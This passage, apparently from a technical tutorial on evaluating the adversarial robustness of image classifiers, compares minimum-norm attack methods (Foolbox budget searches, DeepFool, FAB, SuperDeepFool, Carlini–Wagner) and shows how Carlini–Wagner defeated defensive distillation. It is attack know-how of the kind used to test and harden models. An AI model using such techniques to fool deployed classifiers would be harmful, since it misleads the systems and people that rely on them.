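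The highest score inside the ball falls as the budget shrinks, from 1.228 at ε = 0.80 to 1.021 at 0.70, 1.001 at 0.69 and 0.981 at 0.68. The smallest ball in which the score reaches 1 has radius 0.690. It touches the boundary at (0.352, 0.593), and this point is the smallest adversarial perturbation. Maximising the score in a ball and then shrinking the ball therefore solves the minimum-norm problem, as long as the maximisation succeeds each time.

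With only ten steps, the search slightly overestimates the smallest budget. At ε = 0.70 the attack crosses the boundary on its last step, and at 0.699 it fails, although adversarial perturbations exist for every budget above 0.690. Shrinking the ball with this attack would therefore end at 0.700, which is 1.5% too high. Thirty steps of the same relative size would bring the estimate down to 0.690.

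### Binary search in Foolbox 1 and 2

Foolbox 1.8 and 2.3 wrapped the attack in a binary search over the budget. The search keeps one budget at which the attack failed and one at which it succeeded, tries the value halfway between them, and uses it to replace whichever of the two had the same result. The default was 20 rounds, enough to narrow an interval of length 1 to about a millionth.

By default, the search for the L2 attack started with ε = 0.3 and a step size of 0.05, and ran ten iterations per round. It scaled the step size with ε, keeping it at one sixth of ε. With a fixed step size of 0.05, ten steps could not have reached the edge of a ball of radius 3, while a single step would have been five times the radius of a ball of radius 0.01. With the constant ratio, the attack needed about six steps to reach the edge at any ε and had about four left to move along it.

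Twenty rounds of ten iterations come to 200 gradient computations per image, compared with up to 1000 for a full IterativeGradientAttack search. The actual number can be lower, because by default each run stopped as soon as it found an adversarial perturbation. It can be higher if the starting budget is too small, because the search needs extra runs to find a first success. The documentation does not specify whether these extra runs count towards the 20.

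Binary search can overestimate the smallest budget because it treats every failed attack as proof that no smaller budget can work. Suppose that ρ(x) = 0.4 and the search begins with the interval from 0 to 1. It first tries 0.5, and the attack gets stuck in a local optimum and fails. The search then discards everything below 0.5, so the final estimate is at least 25% too high even if every later run succeeds. Adding rounds cannot correct this because they only search above 0.5, but more steps per round or several random starts might prevent it.

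False failures of this kind can be common. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) compared projected gradient descent with their new attack on six models. They tuned each attack's settings, ran it five times, and measured the size of a perturbation by the largest change to any one entry. On an undefended ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.0006, projected gradient descent left 51.0% of 1000 images correctly classified and the new attack left 37.0%. So projected gradient descent missed an adversarial perturbation within the budget for at least 14% of the images. On a CIFAR-10 network hardened by Madry's team, the gap was only 0.1 percentage points.

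Brendel and colleagues list badly chosen settings, too few steps and masked gradients as reasons for such failures. The first two are fairly easy to check by running the attack again with other settings. If the estimates fall noticeably, the original ones were too high. If they don't, masked gradients may still be the problem.

### Lists of budgets in Foolbox 3

The 2020 rewrite of Foolbox removed the search. In their notes for the version 3 prototype, Rauber and colleagues warned that it made no guarantees about an attack's output, whereas the old Foolbox searched for the smallest perturbation and returned only adversarial samples. Their example attacks 16 photographs with the L2 Basic Iterative Method at ε = 2.0. A ResNet-18 classified 15 of them correctly before the attack and none afterwards.

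That result shows only that the smallest perturbations have an L2 norm of at most 2.0. They are probably much smaller. For ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, Brendel and colleagues used an attack that minimises the L2 distance and found a median of 0.13.

In the finished version 3, the user passes a list of budgets. Foolbox's *Adding Adversarial Attacks*, a guide for developers, describes three return values. The first contains the raw results of the attack, and the second contains the same results with each perturbation shortened, where necessary, to fit the budget. The third is a table of true and false values showing where the attack succeeded, with one row per budget and one column per image.

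All attacks return results in this form, but they produce them in two ways. A fixed-budget attack, such as projected gradient descent, runs again for every budget on the list. A minimum-norm attack runs once, however long the list is, and Foolbox compares the size of the perturbation it found with each budget. To get the distance itself, the user measures the raw result. (The shortened version of a minimum-norm result may have the right label again, because cutting a perturbation down to a budget can take it back across the boundary.)

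The defaults also changed. Those for version 3 come from Foolbox's current documentation, and Foolbox 3.0.2 already had the same ones.

| | L2 Basic Iterative Method, Foolbox 2 | L2 Basic Iterative Method, Foolbox 3 | L2 projected gradient descent, Foolbox 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | ε/6 at the start, ratio kept | 0.2ε | 0.025ε |
| Steps per run | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Random start | no | no | yes |
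| Search over ε | 20 rounds | none | none |
| Combined length of all steps | 1.67ε | 2ε | 1.25ε |

Projected gradient descent takes five times as many steps as the Basic Iterative Method, but its steps are so short that it covers less distance in total (last row). If it starts from x₀, it needs about 40 of its 50 steps to reach the edge of the ball, which leaves about ten to move along it. In the two-pixel example, it fails at ε = 0.70, where the Basic Iterative Method just succeeds.

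A random start can make this worse. Take a two-class linear model, for which the gradient always points in the same direction, and ignore the limits on pixel values. In an image with thousands of entries, a start drawn uniformly from the ball is at the edge and almost perpendicular to the gradient. Each step turns the perturbation a little towards the gradient. After k steps of length α, the part of the perturbation that points along the gradient is about

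ε · tanh(kα/ε).

For 50 steps of 0.025ε this is 0.85ε, so the attack needs a budget about 18% larger than ρ(x) to succeed. The Basic Iterative Method doesn't need the extra budget on this model, because it starts at x₀ and goes straight towards the boundary. Doubling the number of steps to 100 raises 0.85ε to 0.99ε. On a real network, which is not linear, a random start may find a region that the direct path misses, but it is worth trying more than 50 steps when using these defaults to estimate distances.

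### How to get distances from Foolbox 3

To estimate minimal distances, a user can pass a long list of budgets and record the smallest one at which the attack succeeds on each image. The gaps between budgets limit the precision. In Foolbox's *Examples*, the sample code for L-infinity projected gradient descent uses 13 budgets, including 0.003 followed by 0.01. If the attack first succeeds on an image at 0.0031, the recorded budget would be 0.01, more than three times as large.

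A finer list requires many gradient computations. Covering L2 distances from 0.05 to 5 takes 50 budgets if each is 10% larger than the last, which means 500 gradients per image for the Basic Iterative Method and 2500 for projected gradient descent. Binary search would reach the same precision in about six rounds, but different images need different budgets, and Foolbox 3 applies each budget to the whole batch. The user would have to write the search and, in each round, group the images that need the same budget. A list has the advantage that a false failure at one budget does not stop the attack from trying smaller ones.

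Because each budget gets its own run, an image can count as fooled at 0.5 but correctly classified at 0.6. The second result is wrong, because the perturbation that succeeded at 0.5 is also within a budget of 0.6. The sample code averages each row of the table separately, so the robust accuracy it prints could rise as the budget grows. Counting an image as fooled at the smallest budget where the attack succeeds and at every larger budget corrects this.

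Every attack in Foolbox 3 has a method called repeat, which can improve the estimate by running the attack several times and keeping the best result. If an attack with a random start finds an existing perturbation in 30% of runs, at least one of five runs will find it 83% of the time. Repeating an attack without a random start usually doesn't help, because it follows the same path each time.

The other addition is a binary search along the straight line from the original image to the adversarial one. It needs only the model's predictions, and it removes any excess length caused by choosing too large a budget. In the two-pixel example, the point with the highest score for ε = 0.80 is (0.370, 0.709). The line from that point back to x₀ crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.690 from x₀, almost exactly the minimum. The search does not correct a wrong direction, so it cannot remove the 18% excess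 in the linear model.

Foolbox 3 also includes several minimum-norm attacks, which are simpler for most users who want distances. The fixed-budget attacks are a natural fit for measuring robust accuracy at one or two budgets chosen in advance, which requires no search.

### Clipping and the unused part of the budget

Clipping can leave part of the budget unused. For example, when a single step started from the image at (0.5, 0.9) and moved 0.5 in the direction (0.6, 0.8), clipping shortened it to 0.32.

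An iterative attack recovers most of the loss. If the gradient keeps pointing in that direction and the Basic Iterative Method takes its ten default steps of 0.1, the second pixel reaches its limit at the second step, but the first keeps rising. The final perturbation is (0.474, 0.1), with length 0.484. The attack does not reach 0.5 because it projects before it clips. Each new step pushes the second pixel past its limit again, and the projection counts this excess as part of the length, so it shrinks the first pixel's change to keep the total within 0.5.

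A projection that took the pixel limits into account would find the nearest point that satisfies both the budget and the pixel limits. In this example, that point is (0.490, 0.1), which uses the whole budget. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) studied the same problem for the L1 norm and showed that the usual L1 attacks are suboptimal because they ignore the pixel limits. It also showed that an exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the valid range is feasible and works better. This result does not show how much L2 attacks lose, but the loss is probably small for images with few pixels near black or white.

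Rescaling is a related problem with a neat exact solution. Given a direction δ, one wants the factor η for which the perturbation has length ε after clipping. A larger η also causes more clipping, so dividing ε by the length of δ gives too small a factor. A binary search over η works, but it is slow, and one cannot differentiate through it. Rauber and Bethge found a direct method. Let cᵢ be the room that pixel i has left in the direction of its change, which is 1 − xᵢ if δᵢ is positive and xᵢ if it is negative. The squared length after clipping is then

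Σ min(η² δᵢ², cᵢ²).

Each term grows linearly with η² until its pixel reaches the limit, then stays constant. The sum is therefore piecewise linear in η², with a bend wherever a pixel reaches its limit. The algorithm computes these bends, at η² = cᵢ²/δᵢ², and sorts them. It then adds up the segments until the total passes ε² and solves for η² on that last segment.

For the image at (0.5, 0.9), the room is 0.5 for the first pixel and 0.1 for the second. The second pixel reaches its limit at η² = 0.1²/0.8² ≈ 0.0156, and the squared length at that point is also 0.0156. After that, only the change in the first pixel grows, adding 0.36 to the squared length for each unit of η². The squared length reaches the target of 0.25 at η² ≈ 0.667, or η ≈ 0.816. The perturbation is again (0.490, 0.1), with a length of exactly 0.5. The length cannot exceed 0.51 for any factor, because both pixels are then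 at their limits.

The method also works for other norms if the squares are replaced with the matching power, and the whole calculation is differentiable. Rauber and Bethge give training a noise generator as one use for differentiability, because the training signal has to pass through the rescaling and clipping.

In Foolbox, four L2 noise attacks use the exact rescaling, all with "ClippingAware" in their names. They add Gaussian or uniform random noise, either once or in repeated draws (100 by default). Foolbox's original noise attacks from 2017 used a binary search to find the scale. The current documentation doesn't list any gradient attacks that use the exact rescaling. It matters more for the noise attacks, because they choose a direction at random and have no later steps to use up the rest of the budget.

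## DeepFool: stepping to a linear estimate of the boundary

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack that uses the logits and their gradients to estimate how far away the decision boundary is, then moves there in one step. If the label has not changed, the attack makes a new estimate from the new position. Unlike projected gradient descent, it does not need a budget or a step size set in advance.

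### The step for two classes

Let m(x) be the margin of a two-class model, positive while the label is right. Near the current point xᵢ,

m(xᵢ + r) ≈ m(xᵢ) + w · r, where w = ∇m(xᵢ).

The points at which the right-hand side is zero form a flat surface, which is the attack's estimate of the boundary. The shortest way to a flat surface is perpendicular to it, so the step is

r = −(m(xᵢ)/‖w‖₂²) w,

and its length is m(xᵢ)/‖w‖₂. On a linear model this is the smallest adversarial perturbation. GradientAttack finds the same one by trying up to a thousand step lengths, while DeepFool computes it from a single prediction and a single gradient.

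Multiplying all the logits by ten makes the model much more confident but doesn't change this step, because m and w both grow tenfold and the factors cancel. The plain gradient of the cross-entropy loss would shrink almost to zero on such a model.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that DeepFool is a form of Newton's method, which finds a zero of a function by repeatedly solving a linear approximation to it. Newton's method often converges in a few steps, and DeepFool usually needed fewer than three in their experiments. But DeepFool only searches for a point on the boundary, and nothing in the formula steers it towards the point nearest to the original image.

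The steps can also end exactly on the boundary or approach it without crossing. To cross it, the attack multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02.

### Many classes

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class separately. For every class k other than the true class y, it computes

gₖ = fₖ(xᵢ) − f_y(xᵢ) and wₖ = ∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇f_y(xᵢ).

The estimated distance to the boundary with class k is |gₖ|/‖wₖ‖₂. The attack picks the class with the smallest distance, steps by (|gₖ|/‖wₖ‖₂²) wₖ, and repeats the whole calculation until the label changes.

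DeepFool steps toward the class with the nearest estimated boundary, which may not be the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose one class's logit is 1 below the current class's and the gap closes at a rate of 2 per unit of distance, while another's is 2 below but the gap closes at a rate of 10. The estimated distances are 0.5 and 0.2, so DeepFool steps toward the second class, even though its logit is lower.

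If all the logits are linear, the inputs classified with the true label fill a region with flat faces, and the step to the nearest face is the smallest adversarial perturbation (ignoring the limits on pixel values). In the earlier example with two equally probable wrong classes, the cross-entropy gradient led along the diagonal to a perturbation of length 0.71, whereas DeepFool picks one of the two classes and finds a perturbation of length 0.5.

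### Foolbox's settings

Foolbox's current documentation lists four settings for the L2 version: at most 50 steps, 10 candidate classes, an overshoot of 0.02, and a choice between logits and cross-entropy.

The default limit to the ten most likely classes saves the most computation. On ImageNet, it cuts the gradients needed per step from about a thousand to about ten. The attack can then miss an unlikely class whose boundary is close, which makes the estimate too high but still a valid upper bound. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes, so the default includes them all.

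The choice of loss should hardly matter, because the cross-entropy for class k is −fₖ plus a term that is the same for every class. If the attack subtracts one class's cross-entropy from another's, that term cancels, leaving the difference of the logits.

Version 2 of Foolbox allowed 100 steps, and its documentation called DeepFool "close to optimal". The current documentation calls it "simple and fast", which is fairer. On one model in their benchmark, Cinà and colleagues found that Foolbox's version was about twenty times faster than most of the stronger attacks, but its perturbations were far larger than the smallest known. Foolbox's version used 51 predictions and 50 gradient computations, compared with 4 and 20 for the original code. The original seems to reuse each prediction for the gradients of several classes, while Foolbox makes a new prediction for each gradient.

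### The results of 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the attack on six networks. They divided the L2 length of each perturbation by the L2 length of the image and averaged the ratios over the test set. They compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and with Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 attack, which solves a series of optimisation problems with L-BFGS. The table gives the average relative perturbation and, in brackets, the time per image.

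| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign method | L-BFGS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 20% (110 ms) | 100% (20 ms) | 25% (over 4 s) |
| MNIST, fully connected | 11% (50 ms) | 39% (10 ms) | 12% (over 2 s) |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 2.3% (1100 ms) | 12% (180 ms) | 2.4% (over 50 s) |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 3.0% (220 ms) | 13% (50 ms) | 3.9% (over 7 s) |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 0.27% (510 ms) | 3.5% (50 ms) | not run |
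| ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 0.19% (800 ms) | 4.7% (80 ms) | not run |

(The ImageNet times are from a graphics card and the others from a laptop without one.)

DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than the L-BFGS attack and ran more than thirty times faster. It was roughly four to ten times slower than the single-step attack, but its perturbations were 3.5 to 25 times smaller.

That last comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage. For the single-step attack, the researchers used one step length for the whole test set, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images. Most images therefore got a larger perturbation than they needed. When Brendel and colleagues later searched for a step length for each image, the gap between the two attacks was a factor of two to four on most networks.

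The sign step is also better suited to the L-infinity norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any one pixel, than to L2. The 2015 paper repeats the comparison in this norm on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using an adapted version of DeepFool. The single-step perturbations were 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's, compared with 3.5 to 5 times in L2, so the choice of norm accounts for a good part of the L2 gap, though not all of it.

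The researchers also trained the four smaller networks further on perturbed images. Five passes over images perturbed by DeepFool raised the measured robustness of the MNIST networks by about half. Training on images from the fast gradient sign method made some networks less robust and raised LeNet's error on MNIST from 1% to 4.4%. The researchers suspected that these perturbations were too large, and found that doubling or tripling DeepFool's perturbations also reduced the benefit of training on them. Because they measured robustness with DeepFool itself, some of the improvement may only mean that DeepFool does worse against networks trained on its own output.

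### Why the distances are often too large

The two-pixel example with the curved boundary shows the problem in one step. The gradient of the score at the start is (1, 0.5), and the score has to rise by 1. DeepFool therefore moves by 1/1.25 times the gradient, to (0.8, 0.4), a distance of 0.894. The score there is 1.16 instead of 1, because the linear estimate ignores the squared term. The label has changed, so the attack stops. The 2% overshoot then brings the perturbation's length to 0.912, compared with 0.690 for the smallest adversarial perturbation.

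GradientAttack moves in the same direction but finds a perturbation of size 0.785, because it tries short steps first. DeepFool's perturbation is longer than necessary in that direction, and a different direction would give a smaller one. DeepFool corrects neither error because it stops at the first misclassified point and doesn't search along the boundary for a closer one.

Both errors are common on real networks. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) scaled down DeepFool's perturbations for 1000 images on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The share of fooled images fell sharply only at about 90% of the original length, whereas even a slight reduction would have restored the right label if the perturbations had ended on the boundary.

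They also measured the angle between each perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image. The two should be parallel at the nearest boundary point. The average cosine was 0.89 for LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 for the ResNet-18, an angle of about 82 degrees.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that a line search back towards the original image shortened DeepFool's perturbations by 15 to 19% on one ordinary and three hardened CIFAR-10 networks. The shortened perturbations were still 9 to 78% longer than those of the improved attack, so a wrong direction can add far more length than overshoot does.

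The size of DeepFool's error also depends on the network, which makes comparisons between models risky. The same researchers trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Adding the layer raised the median distance found by DeepFool from 0.40 to 0.90, but the improved attack's median rose only from 0.16 to 0.21.

### Variants that look for a closer point

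Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, describe DeepFool as very fast but of low quality. Their own attack, known as FAB, keeps the linear estimate of the boundary but projects two points onto it: the current point xᵢ and the original image x₀. The next point is a weighted average,

xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α) P(xᵢ) + α P(x₀),

where P gives the nearest point of the estimated boundary within the valid pixel range. The second term pulls the search towards x₀. Its weight α is small when xᵢ is already close to the boundary, because the linear estimate is only reliable near xᵢ.

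When FAB finds a misclassified point, it moves 10% of the way back towards x₀ and continues from there. In the two-pixel example, ignoring FAB's small overshoot, the first four misclassified points are at distances of 0.894, 0.784, 0.767 and 0.750. The attack moves along the boundary towards the minimum, but this takes many more gradient computations. At the end, it runs a short search along the line to x₀.

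Croce and Hein tested the changes separately on a hardened MNIST network, though only for the L-infinity norm. The pull towards x₀ improved on DeepFool even without the backward move. The attack did worse with the backward move alone than with both changes.

SuperDeepFool makes a smaller change. It runs DeepFool until the label changes at some point x̃, computes the direction w perpendicular to the boundary there, and replaces x̃ with

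x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀) · w / ‖w‖₂²) w.

The projection gives the point nearest to x₀ on a flat surface through x̃. If the model's label is correct again at that point, the attack repeats both stages. It finishes with a line search. In the two-pixel example, the projection moves (0.8, 0.4) to (0.491, 0.638), which is 0.805 from x₀. The line search reduces that distance to 0.694, so one extra gradient has removed nearly all of the error.

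Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the three attacks on several networks. The table gives the median L2 distance, with the average number of gradient computations in brackets.

| Network | DeepFool | FAB | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.26 (14) | 0.11 (100) | 0.09 (25) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.31 (23) | 0.10 (900) | 0.09 (37) |
| ImageNet, hardened ResNet-50 | 1.36 (34) | 0.81 (900) | 0.80 (49) |
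| MNIST, hardened network | 5.31 (43) | 3.34 (10,000) | 1.37 (52) |

SuperDeepFool does not always find the smallest perturbation. On the hardened MNIST network, another attack found a smaller L2 perturbation, 1.26, using 1000 gradients. SuperDeepFool also has no overall guarantee of convergence, and like other gradient attacks, it can give misleading results when gradients are masked.

DeepFool's reported distances seem to depend on the code or the set-up. A separate comparison in the same paper gives 0.19 instead of 0.26 for an ordinary Wide ResNet. Brendel and colleagues' 2017 result for Foolbox's DeepFool on a ResNet-50 converts to an L2 distance of about 0.11, roughly a third of the 0.31 in the table. These two results are not directly comparable because the networks' weights and the test images may differ, but a gap that large is a reason to quote DeepFool distances with their source.

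FAB became one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard package for testing robustness. In 2026, the strongest L2 combinations no longer relied on this family. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled sets of minimum-norm attacks from a pool without DeepFool, FAB or SuperDeepFool. Their smallest L2 set did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 hardened networks not used to choose the attacks. They did not test SuperDeepFool, so it might have improved the results. One of the attacks they used sets its starting budget with a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, similar to DeepFool's.

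Other recent work adapts DeepFool to different purposes. *MiniFool* (2025), written for particle and astroparticle physics, replaces the distance to the boundary with a cost based on the data's measurement uncertainty, so that a change counts as small if measurement error could plausibly have produced it. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) runs DeepFool on images already identified as adversarial to recover their correct labels. If the original attack only just crossed the boundary, crossing the nearest boundary again probably returns the image to its true class.

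Foolbox's current list of attacks includes neither FAB nor SuperDeepFool, but users can still shorten DeepFool's perturbations with the library's binary search towards the original image.

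## The Carlini–Wagner attack: trading size against misclassification

The Carlini–Wagner attack, unlike DeepFool, keeps running after it reaches a misclassified point. It adds the perturbation's size to the model's margin, and an optimiser lowers the sum over thousands of steps.

### The penalty idea

The approach goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They wanted the shortest perturbation that makes a network give a chosen wrong label t. Because a label has no gradient to follow, they replaced that condition with a penalty:

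minimise c‖δ‖₂ + L(x + δ, t) over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^N.

The loss L is large while the network considers label t unlikely, so lowering it pushes the input towards t, while the first term keeps the perturbation short. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients, and repeated this for different values of c. (The paper describes a search for the smallest c that works. But c multiplies the length here, so the shortest perturbation should come from the largest c that still works.)

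This method only approximates the minimum because neural networks are not convex. With a convex loss, it would find the exact minimum. Foolbox 2 included an L-BFGS attack, but the current version does not.

### The Carlini–Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the penalty but squared the length, moved c to the other term and chose a different loss. For any wrong label, their attack solves

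minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ), where h(x′) = max(m(x′), −κ),

and m is the margin, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. To aim for a particular label t, one replaces m with the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t.

With κ = 0, the loss h is positive while the input is classified correctly and zero once it is misclassified. Only the distance term then remains, and it pulls the input back towards x. If the input crosses back over the boundary, h pushes it out again, so the attack can move along the boundary to a point closer to x. With a positive κ, called the confidence, h keeps pushing until the wrong class leads by κ. This makes the perturbation larger, so κ should stay at 0 when estimating distances.

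Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after comparing seven on MNIST. With random target labels, the average distance was 4.35 for the cross-entropy loss and 3.47 for the logit difference. They call these L2 distances, but the values match the paper's later results only if they are squared distances, which would make the true gap about 12%. When the difference was computed from probabilities instead of logits, the attack succeeded on only 44% of the images.

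Probabilities work badly in the loss because they change unevenly. On a straight line from an image to an adversarial one, the target's logit rises almost linearly, but its probability stays near zero and then rises sharply. A loss built on probabilities therefore needs a very large c to start the search, and this c is far too large near the boundary. For one such loss, the average c was a million.

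To keep pixels valid, the attack does not optimise δ directly. It writes the perturbed image as

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and optimises w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives pixels between 0 and 1. One drawback is that a pixel with value p changes by only 2p(1 − p) per unit of w. That is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but about 0.02 for one at 0.01, so very dark and very bright pixels respond slowly at first.

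The alternative to tanh is to clip pixels after every step. Carlini and Wagner warned that this can disturb optimisers with momentum, which carry over part of earlier steps. But in their tests with the logit loss, clipping did as well as tanh (3.41 for clipping, 3.47 for tanh), so the choice of loss mattered more.

The attack uses the Adam optimiser, which scales each entry's step according to the recent size of its gradient. Plain gradient descent found equally good solutions but took longer.

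### What c does

At the nearest boundary point, the distance term pulls the input back with strength 2ρ(x), and the loss pushes it out with strength c‖∇m‖₂. The attack can therefore settle there only if

c ≥ 2ρ(x)/‖∇m‖₂.

In the two-pixel example with the curved boundary, ρ(x) is 0.690 and the gradient at the nearest point has length 1.96, so c must be at least 0.704. With a smaller c, the sum is lowest at a point that still has the right label, so the attack fails.

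Any larger c would in principle work equally well in this example, because the nearest boundary point still gives the lowest sum, but the steps have finite length and a large c makes them overshoot. The table shows 30 steps of plain gradient descent with step size 0.1 and clipping.

| c | First success | Shortest perturbation found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | none |
| 0.75 | step 29 | 0.691 |
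| 1 | step 11 | 0.698 |
| 10 | step 1 | 0.724 |

With c = 10, the loss pushes the input far past the boundary each time it returns to the correctly classified side. With c = 0.75, the input approaches the boundary slowly and crosses it almost exactly at the point nearest the original input.

Carlini and Wagner saw the same pattern on MNIST. Below c = 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. Taking the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best for 70% of the images, and within 30% for 98%.

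Each input needs its own c because the c given by the formula depends on the input's distance from the boundary. If one image is ten times as far from the boundary as another and the logits are equally steep, it needs a c ten times as large. A single value would either fail on the distant image or overshoot on the near one. The right c also varies between models. At the same distance, a model whose logits are a hundred times as steep needs a c one hundredth as large.

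### The search and Foolbox's defaults

In *l2_attack.py*, Carlini (2016) searches for c separately for each image. The code multiplies c by ten until a round succeeds, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. Each round starts from the original image, and the code keeps the closest adversarial image found at any step of any round.

In the two-pixel example, a search starting at c = 0.001 first succeeds at c = 1, in the fourth round. With enough steps per round, the remaining five rounds bring c down to 0.719, close to the threshold of 0.704. If an image needed c = 1000, the first success would come in round seven, leaving only two rounds to refine c.

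Foolbox now uses the same starting c and the same number of rounds and steps as Carlini's code. Version 2 had a much smaller default search, according to its documentation.

| | Foolbox 2 | Foolbox 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Search rounds | 5 | 9 |
| Steps per round, at most | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Step size | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Starting c | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Gradients per image, at most | 5,000 | 90,000 |

Early stopping, which is on by default, usually keeps the total well below 90,000 gradients. In Carlini's code, this option checks the loss after every tenth of the allowed steps and ends the round if the loss has fallen by less than 0.01%. With 10,000 steps, a round can end after about 1,000 at the earliest, so nine rounds take between about 9,000 and 90,000 gradients. In 2017, Brendel and colleagues measured an average of 16,000 gradients for the attack on a ResNet-50.

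Foolbox's current documentation describes early stopping differently: the inner search stops as soon as it finds an adversarial example. Taken literally, this would end each round before the distance term could shorten the perturbation. The wording is probably a mistake, because the documentation for version 2 describes a check for stalled progress. A very similar implementation from Baidu (2019) also describes such a check, and a comment in it states that optimisation continues after a success. A user who wants to be sure can turn early stopping off, though each round will then run all its steps.

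Cutting the number of steps can save a lot of time. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 steps 92% of the time, so a limit of 1,000 should usually lose little accuracy on small networks like theirs. Much lower limits are riskier because, according to Foolbox's older documentation, too few steps require a large step size and produce poor results.

Too few steps also mislead the search over c. If the two-pixel attack gets only 15 steps, c = 0.75 fails because the input has not yet reached the boundary. The search takes this as a sign that c is too small and moves up. At c = 1 the attack succeeds with a perturbation of 0.715, which is 3.6% above the minimum. A short run also checks for stalled progress more often, so a brief pause can end a round too soon. All of these errors make the estimate too high. (DDN, a later attack in Foolbox, aims for similar distances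 in about 100 steps.)

### The original results

Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 images from each of three datasets. Their attack succeeded on every image. The table gives mean L2 distances.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, any wrong label | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Carlini–Wagner, easiest wrong label | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Carlini–Wagner, random wrong label | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
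| Carlini–Wagner, hardest wrong label | 2.60 | 0.51 | 2.22 |

DeepFool's perturbations were 1.6 to 5 times as long as those of the Carlini–Wagner attack. But the comparison favours the new attack, because Carlini and Wagner ran it separately for every wrong label (100 random ones on ImageNet) and kept the closest result, while they ran DeepFool once.

The CIFAR-10 result for DeepFool also looks too high. In Brendel and colleagues' later comparison, which used a network of the same design, DeepFool's median was 0.13, slightly below Carlini–Wagner's. The difference between means and medians could explain part of the gap. Carlini and Wagner also wrote their own version of DeepFool, which may have worked less well than Foolbox's.

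Rounding pixels to the usual 256 brightness levels can undo such small perturbations, so Carlini and Wagner counted successes only after rounding. When rounding made an attack fail, they could repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

DeepFool was the only earlier L2 attack in Carlini and Wagner's comparison. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) added single-step and iterative gradient attacks, using random target labels. The table gives the mean L2 distance over successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

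| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 3.28 (35%) | 1.16 (43%) | 6.82 (1%) |
| Ten gradient steps | 2.41 (100%) | 0.49 (100%) | 2.36 (100%) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.97 (100%) | 0.39 (100%) | 0.71 (100%) |

Going from one step to ten made the biggest difference to the success rate. The Carlini–Wagner attack then shortened the perturbations by about a fifth on the two small datasets and by 70% on ImageNet. But it could use up to 9,000 gradients per image, while the iterative attack used ten for each budget it tried, so this table cannot show how much of the improvement came from the better objective and how much from the extra steps.

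### Breaking defensive distillation

The attack became well known for defeating defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. To apply the defence, the developer first trains a network with its logits divided by a number T, the temperature, and records the probabilities it gives to the training images. The developer then trains a second network of the same design on those probabilities, also at temperature T, and uses it without the division.

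Training at T = 100 makes the logits about a hundred times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner measured the average sum of their absolute values as 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. Without the division, the softmax then gives probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss often rounds to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. (They list DeepFool among the attacks that fail for this reason, but Foolbox's version works on the logits by default and should avoid the problem.)

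Their own loss uses the logits, so it kept a usable gradient and succeeded on every image.

| Mean L2 distance | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest wrong label | 1.36 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, random wrong label | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest wrong label | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, random wrong label | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. That seems a little strong for CIFAR-10, where the distances roughly doubled, but they were still small, far smaller than a 0.5% success rate would suggest. On MNIST, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had almost no effect on the mean distance (a correlation of −0.05), although it sharply reduced the success of an older attack.

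Carlini and Wagner (2016) had already used a simpler repair in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They shrank the inputs to the softmax and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack reached the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

Raising the confidence κ gave a second way to attack the distilled network. With κ = 40, adversarial images made on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one almost every time, without any gradients from it. Such images show that a defence has failed, but their perturbations are larger than necessary, so the perturbation sizes are poor estimates of ρ(x).

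### Adding an L1 term

EAD, the elastic-net attack of Chen and colleagues, adds the sum of the absolute changes to the objective:

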